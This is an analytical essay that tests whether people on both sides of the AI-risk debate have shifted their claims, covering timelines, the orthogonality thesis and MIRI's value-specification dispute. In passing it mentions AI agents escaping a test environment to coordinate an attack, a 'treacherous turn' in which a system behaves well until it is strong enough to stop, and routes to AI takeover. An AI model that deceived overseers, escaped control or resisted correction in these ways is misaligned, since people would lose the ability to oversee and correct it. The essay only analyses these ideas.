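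Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, doesn't rely on dates. Yascha Mounk introduced him in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, in September 2026, as someone who has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence. Kaplan said he couldn't categorically rule out that AI would wipe out humanity, but he put it on a level with aliens landing tomorrow and called it "a made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films.

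A critic who says Kaplan is making the old dismissal with a new excuse would need an earlier statement in which Kaplan himself gave distance as his reason. Without one, we should conclude that his claim has not shifted, and the remaining question is whether his probability is right. The comparison with aliens is a poor argument for that probability, because people have already seen AI agents leave a test environment and coordinate an attack, while nobody has seen an alien craft approach the Earth.

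Some people have openly corrected their timelines. *Updating my AI timelines*, a short forum post, is one example. Earlier that year, its author had offered to bet against people with short timelines. In the post, he writes that he has since "modified [his] views substantially" and lists his reasons.

Toner's observation also depends on which people she had in view. A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, an Effective Altruism Forum post linking to her essay, suggested that long timelines had become short only in technology circles. The commenter said that two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. The physicists laughed, and one replied, "not in our lifetimes".

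### Whether the advice moved with the date

People who said "not for 30 years, so preparing would be a waste of time" based their conclusion on the date. If they now say 10 or 20 years, which used to be the short estimate, their argument no longer supports that conclusion.

The old conclusion was shakier than it looked even with the old dates, because a median isn't a guarantee. As a rough model, suppose that advanced AI has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it hasn't arrived yet. Someone whose median is m years away then gives it a chance of

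1 − 0.5^(t/m)

of arriving within t years.

| Median | Chance of arrival within 10 years |
|---|---|
| 60 years | 11% |
| 30 years | 21% |
| 20 years | 29% |
| 10 years | 50% |

A person with a median of 30 years should therefore have given about a one-in-five chance that it would come within ten years. The claim that took 8,500 words to make in 2016, a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, corresponds to a median of about 130 years. Forecasters who expect progress to start slowly and then speed up would give a lower chance for the first decade, but not zero.

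So the advice should have changed, and for some people it has. Toner argues for immediate investment in safety research and policy. The sceptics' advice mostly hasn't changed, but that is inconsistent only for those whose advice depended on when advanced AI would arrive. LeCun shortened his estimate and still rejects fears of a takeover because he believes developers will build safe systems. Kaplan's advice depends on his low probability estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades and still recommend preparing now. None of them made the argument that Toner attributes to the old long-timelines camp, so none of them is inconsistent in this way.

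The claim that "there is no evidence that it is coming soon" is very hard to defend given what AI systems could do by the autumn of 2026. In November, a single issue of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, reported new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mowshowitz thought AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added that it might not. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, saying "superintelligence is arriving". He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician who believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, with help from the company's model Claude. Nobody had verified the proof at the time, and Wang's statement is an industry executive's forecast.

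Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", published in August 2026 and listed in *At a glance*, provides evidence on the other side. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had set the questions rejected both results. The "yet" in the title sensibly allows for agents to improve. A sceptic can still reasonably say that human-level AI is 15 years away, but would need to explain which of the remaining obstacles will take that long.

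| Date | Claim | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (Etzioni) | Most leading researchers expect superintelligence in more than 25 years, or never. | It is no threat to humanity. | Undetermined without his later dates |
| 2018 onwards (Brooks) | No robot will understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050. | People should distrust the hype. | No shift |
| March to October 2024 (LeCun) | Human-level AI might take several years, not at least a decade. | Fears of a takeover are still ridiculous. | Undetermined; the conclusion rests on control |
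| September 2026 (Kaplan) | Extinction by AI is about as likely as aliens landing. | Nobody needs to worry about it. | No shift found |

The verdict on Kaplan would change if he had said in an old interview that "it's too far off to worry about." Whether he had since retreated or corrected himself would depend on what he said once he could no longer rely on that timeline. The verdict on Brooks would change if he had changed his 2050 date in a New Year's review without acknowledging the change. For the long-timelines camp as a whole, the best evidence would be a list of people who wrote before 2022 that nobody should prepare because advanced AI was decades away, along with what each recommends now.

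## The same tests applied to warnings about AI

People who warn about AI also make claims of different strengths, and their critics accuse them of the same evasions. A fair method should detect those evasions as readily as it detects a commentator's shift from "never" to "not for decades".

The ranking works in reverse. A denial puts an upper limit on the chance of some harm, whereas a warning puts a lower limit on it:

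P(D(S, h, t)) ≥ p,

where D(S, h, t) again means that some AI system in the range S does harm of severity h or worse by the date t. The warning gets weaker if p falls, t moves later, h becomes less severe, or S grows. Someone who goes from "AI will probably wipe us out by 2035" to "AI could do terrible damage this century" has weakened the claim in three ways.

### From "possible" to "likely"

Critics often say that people who warn about AI assert "doom is likely" when unchallenged, but defend the weaker claim that "advanced AI could be dangerous" when someone objects. Hardly anyone would dispute the weaker claim, since the same could be said of human cloning.

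*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, brings this charge against the use of one particular idea. The *orthogonality thesis*, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The post distinguishes three claims that people make under that name:

- A very intelligent AI could have almost any goals, so it won't necessarily be friendly.
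- There is a substantial chance that it will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so it will almost certainly be unfriendly.

The post calls the first claim the motte and the other two an inner and an outer bailey. Its main point is correct: an argument that something is possible gives almost no evidence of how likely it is.

People who hold the third claim usually add that friendly goals are a tiny part of all possible goals. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asks why we should expect to hit such a small target without a specific reason. One possible reason is that developers are aiming at it. Suppose only one possible goal in a thousand is compatible with human survival, but training makes each compatible goal a thousand times as likely as each of the others. The odds of a compatible goal are then 1,000 to 999, or about even. These numbers are invented,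 but they show that we can conclude little from the size of the target until we know how well developers can aim.

The evidence that people confuse the three claims is thin. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis means that intelligence and goals are unrelated or only extremely weakly related. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible, though a comment may have steered them. Neither poll can show that anybody moved from one claim to another.

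The post also quotes William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which says that an AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. But MacAskill is describing a scenario that people associate with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which doesn't commit him to predicting it. Bostrom's definition includes the words "in principle", and the post accepts that he didn't mean to mislead. So neither of them shifts his claim here. However, someone who cites the definition as proof that doom is likely commits the fallacy "motte, therefore bailey".

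Here too, how strong a claim a campaigner needs depends on what they recommend. Suppose the hypothetical precaution from earlier, which would avert a loss of 50 units if catastrophe were otherwise certain, is a worldwide ban that costs 20 units. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 40 per cent. "Doom is likely" would support it, but "AI could be dangerous" would not. A campaigner who retreats to the second claim and still demands the ban has dropped the premise that supported it. A campaigner who has always put the chance at 5 per cent, and asks for safety tests that cost 1 unit, doesn't need to claim that doom is likely.

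### Who does the harm

In a 2023 interview, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, who wrote that year's essay on the "illusion" of existential risk with Richards and Agüera y Arcas, described two other ways people shift the argument. Sridhar had met people who began with an AI with its own goals, then switched to a human organisation using a powerful AI. Lajoie said that when he explains why extinction doesn't greatly worry him, people typically bring up other very bad risks and imply that he is denying those too.

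Sridhar's example is a switch, because a machine could pursue its own goals without anyone misusing it, and people could misuse an obedient machine. The difference affects what to do, since making AI more obedient may help a terrorist as much as a doctor. But someone who said from the start that *either* route could lead to catastrophe is only moving between two parts of the same claim. The usual four-step argument for AI risk includes both routes in its second step.

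In Lajoie's example, the other person makes two mistakes at once. They weaken their own claim, from extinction to serious harm, and they strengthen his, from "extinction is unlikely" to "nothing very bad will happen". Neither researcher named anyone or gave a date, so the verdict on the people they met must be undetermined. But they had a good remedy. They asked the interviewer to say "rogue AI takeover" instead of "existential risk", which settles the topic before anybody disagrees about it.

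*AI Doomer Doublethink*, a 2026 newsletter essay, complains that when interviewers asked the head of ControlAI, a campaign group, about current problems such as fake sexual images, he did his best to talk about extinction instead. Changing the subject may be irritating, but it is a retreat only if he also gave up a claim. The essay describes some people who warn of doom as grifters, then says its author neither knows nor cares whether they are diverting attention on purpose. The second position is better because the essay offers no separate evidence of motive.

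### Arguments that replaced one another

Another suspicion is that people who warn about AI have kept their conclusion while changing their reasons. Adamczewski, who was then working in the field at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined this in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019).

He starts from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which assumes that AI will probably improve in a sudden jump rather than gradually. Three other parts of the book's argument depend on that jump. It lets one system become far more powerful than every rival, it leaves people no chance to learn by trial and error, and it makes a "treacherous turn" likely, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Without a jump, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught.

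By 2019 other arguments had become prominent:

| Argument | Source of the danger | Does it need a sudden jump? | Harm claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI with the wrong goals | Yes | Existential catastrophe is likely |
| Paul Christiano and Katja Grace | AI with the wrong goals | No | Human values gradually lose influence |
| Others | Misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes values | Not crucially | Rarely existential |

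Adamczewski adds that the newer arguments were generally less detailed. One question they left open was why developers couldn't correct a gradually improving system while it was still weak. A commenter on the essay answers that developers might notice a fault they couldn't fix, but keep using the system because it was "aligned enough" to be profitable.

Different arguments had become prominent, but that doesn't show that Bostrom or anyone else retreated. Another commenter suggests that some people were already worried about misuse in 2010 but weren't yet considered part of the field. Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, is confident that average views had moved over three years, away from expecting sudden jumps and very short timelines, though he says his memory of the earlier mood may be exaggerated.

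The older argument did not disappear either. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment would fail even if progress were gradual. According to *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM*, several reviewers think the book's case still depends on a jump.

Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists six separate arguments for working on AI safety, from the danger of a machine seizing control to the bare claim that anything with such a large impact deserves study. Ngo calls it a warning sign of motivated reasoning when a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change. But he also imagines people in the 1930s who worried about nuclear weapons for different reasons: deliberate use, an accident, a much larger chain reaction than anyone expected, or political instability. They could have disagreed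 completely about the reason and still been right to worry.

Whether the probability moved is a better test than whether the reasons changed. Suppose a researcher gives sudden takeover a 20 per cent chance and gradual loss of control an independent 5 per cent. Her total is

1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24.

If she then decides that a jump is very unlikely, and cuts the first figure to 2 per cent, her total should fall to about 7 per cent. If she keeps it at 24 per cent, she needs a reason for raising the second figure other than making up the difference. She may not have to change her total at all if her first figure was already low. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay thought that many people who prepare for a sudden jump consider it unlikely, and prepare because the stakes are so high.

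The new argument also has to support the old recommendation. Misuse that kills thousands of people is a good reason for safeguards, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction should be a global priority. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports that Garfinkel found some newer arguments plausible but hard to evaluate, because nobody had yet set them out at length.

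### Two senses of "intelligence"

Authors writing about AI risk don't always mean the same thing by "AI". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, found that some compare machines with people at games such as chess, while others define dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience. This isn't equivocation, because the different meanings come from different authors. The reviewers also describe many of the claims as bold but unsubstantiated. However, their sample left out books and blogs, where Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano made most of their arguments, so it is a poor guide to the best case for the risk.

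Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think they have found a change of meaning within a single argument. They reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The first is about *general* intelligence, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually every field. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to whatever goal one has. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow.

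They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the machine should be able to do what people do, including think about its goals and give up a monstrous one. That makes the second premise doubtful.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is hard to defend. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human being and threatens nobody, because it only calculates moves in the game. To become dangerous, such a system would have to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to reason beyond the game in this way should also be able to consider whether winning at Go is worth killing people for. They see no principled reason to suppose it could do the first but not the second.

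Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and grants that it could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But its only standard for what counts as better is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It might switch if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and offered it a mountain of paperclips in return.

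He therefore distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. More intelligence makes people less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Likewise, a machine for which "bad" means "fewer wins at Go" can consider whether killing everybody is bad in itself and correctly answer no.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is arbitrary. The thought about the off switch concerns means, while the thought about whether winning matters needs some other standard of value. But Häggström also says that a machine which gave up paperclips for something worthier never had paperclips as its final goal. That makes the claim true by definition, so it is no evidence about whether anyone will build machines with such fixed goals. He admits his reasoning here is slightly circular.

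He also concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. Even then we might not be safe, because if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains with something that produced more of it.

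Häggström concludes only that the risk is above zero, because those three claims might be false. He adds in a footnote that by this he doesn't mean "very small", and that his own estimate is around 10 per cent over the next hundred years, for reasons he gives in a book. This is a good way to make a weak claim and a strong one together, because he says which argument supports each.

Bostrom's 2012 paper uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, so a defender who reads the second premise that way is clarifying it. Häggström repairs the argument by reading the first premise that way too, but this changes the premise, because Bostrom defines superintelligence more broadly. Müller and Cannon warn that they could well be wrong and accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage, so citing them as having shown that AI is safe greatly overstates their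 claim.

### What a machine knows and what it wants

The longest dispute about old warnings concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should have become somewhat more optimistic after GPT-4. He separates three problems:

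1. getting an AI to understand what people value
2. obtaining an explicit function that people can use to judge how good any outcome is
3. getting an AI to care about maximising that function

Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought the first was the difficulty and always expected trouble with the third. But he says MIRI also treated the second as hard, and that GPT-4 made it look much easier. People can describe a situation to the model and get back a judgement about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

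Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it *prefers*, and that the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes the target for those preferences so small. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was answering a claim that Barnett had expressly said he was not making.

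The older texts that Barnett quotes support each of them in part. In Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her because he failed to ask for what he really wanted. The story is plainly about specifying a wish, though the later point about a small target is also a fair reading.

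MIRI's 2017 research agenda states more clearly that a system smart enough to work out the intended goal isn't sufficient, because people must also build it to *pursue* that goal. The agenda made Yudkowsky's distinction six years before the dispute. But the same passage calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible", and proposes that machines learn them from data. In a talk that year, Soares used the film *Fantasia* as an example. In it, Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room because his instructions left out most of what he cared about. Soares said most of the critical work lay in learning the right values and connecting them properly to the part of the system that acts.

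| Claim | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would understand people but might not care. | The 2017 agenda already makes the distinction. | No shift |
| Complex wishes are a small target for an AI's preferences. | The essay on wishes allows this reading. | Clarification |
| AI would not understand language this well so early. | One of Yudkowsky's colleagues wrote that neither of them had predicted it, and that it changed some of their models. | Correction |
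| Most of the difficulty lies in pointing an AI at any goal at all. | Soares says he has long thought so, but the 2017 talk names two tasks without weighing them. | Undetermined |

The last verdict would change to clarification if a text from before GPT-4 called specifying values the smaller task. It would change to retreat if such a text called it the larger task and Soares had then denied that under criticism. The 2017 agenda would contradict anyone at MIRI who now said that specifying values had never seemed hard.

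According to a later reply in the discussion, the important concepts to specify are ones such as "corrigibility", a willingness to accept correction, which ordinary people don't have as a value and so don't supply in the training data. This is less of a switch from specifying everything people care about than it sounds, because Soares had already recommended in 2017 that developers begin with limited goals instead of trying to solve all of morality. Another commenter answered that people do write about such concepts, so a language model can learn them too.

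Suppose success requires both specifying the right goal and getting the machine to adopt it. How much Barnett's point should change an estimate of success then depends on the chance of the second step. If the two chances are 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of success is 0.1, and if evidence from GPT-4 raises the first chance to 0.9, the chance of success rises only to 0.18. If the second chance is 0.8 instead, the same evidence raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.72. Barnett can therefore be right about the evidence, and someone who thinks the second step is unlikely to succeed would still have reason to be pessimistic.

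Bensinger asked for a concrete way that a good grasp of language would make a superintelligence safer. A sceptical reply had pointed out that a programmer could also have the machine phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the person would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes it. One commenter suggested making systems reason in ordinary text that people can read. That would help only if the text reflected what drives the system's behaviour, which again raises the third problem.

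### Several routes and several obstacles

A person who warns about AI can lose an argument about one route to catastrophe and still have others, because only one route has to succeed. A person who dismisses the risk has a different fallback. Every step on a route has to happen, so they can lose an argument about one obstacle and still point to another.

Say there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with four steps, and each step has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it. By the product rule each route has a 6.25 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

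1 − (1 − 0.0625)³ ≈ 0.18.

If a critic shows that one route is impossible, the total falls to 12 per cent. If someone instead shows that one step on a route is certain because the obstacle to it won't hold, the total rises to 23 per cent. Both sides should revise their estimate in either case, though neither argument refutes the other side.

The routes, like the obstacles, have to be as independent as the speaker claims. Misuse, war and gradual loss of control all become much less likely if AI progress stalls, so evidence of a stall could weaken the case for all three.
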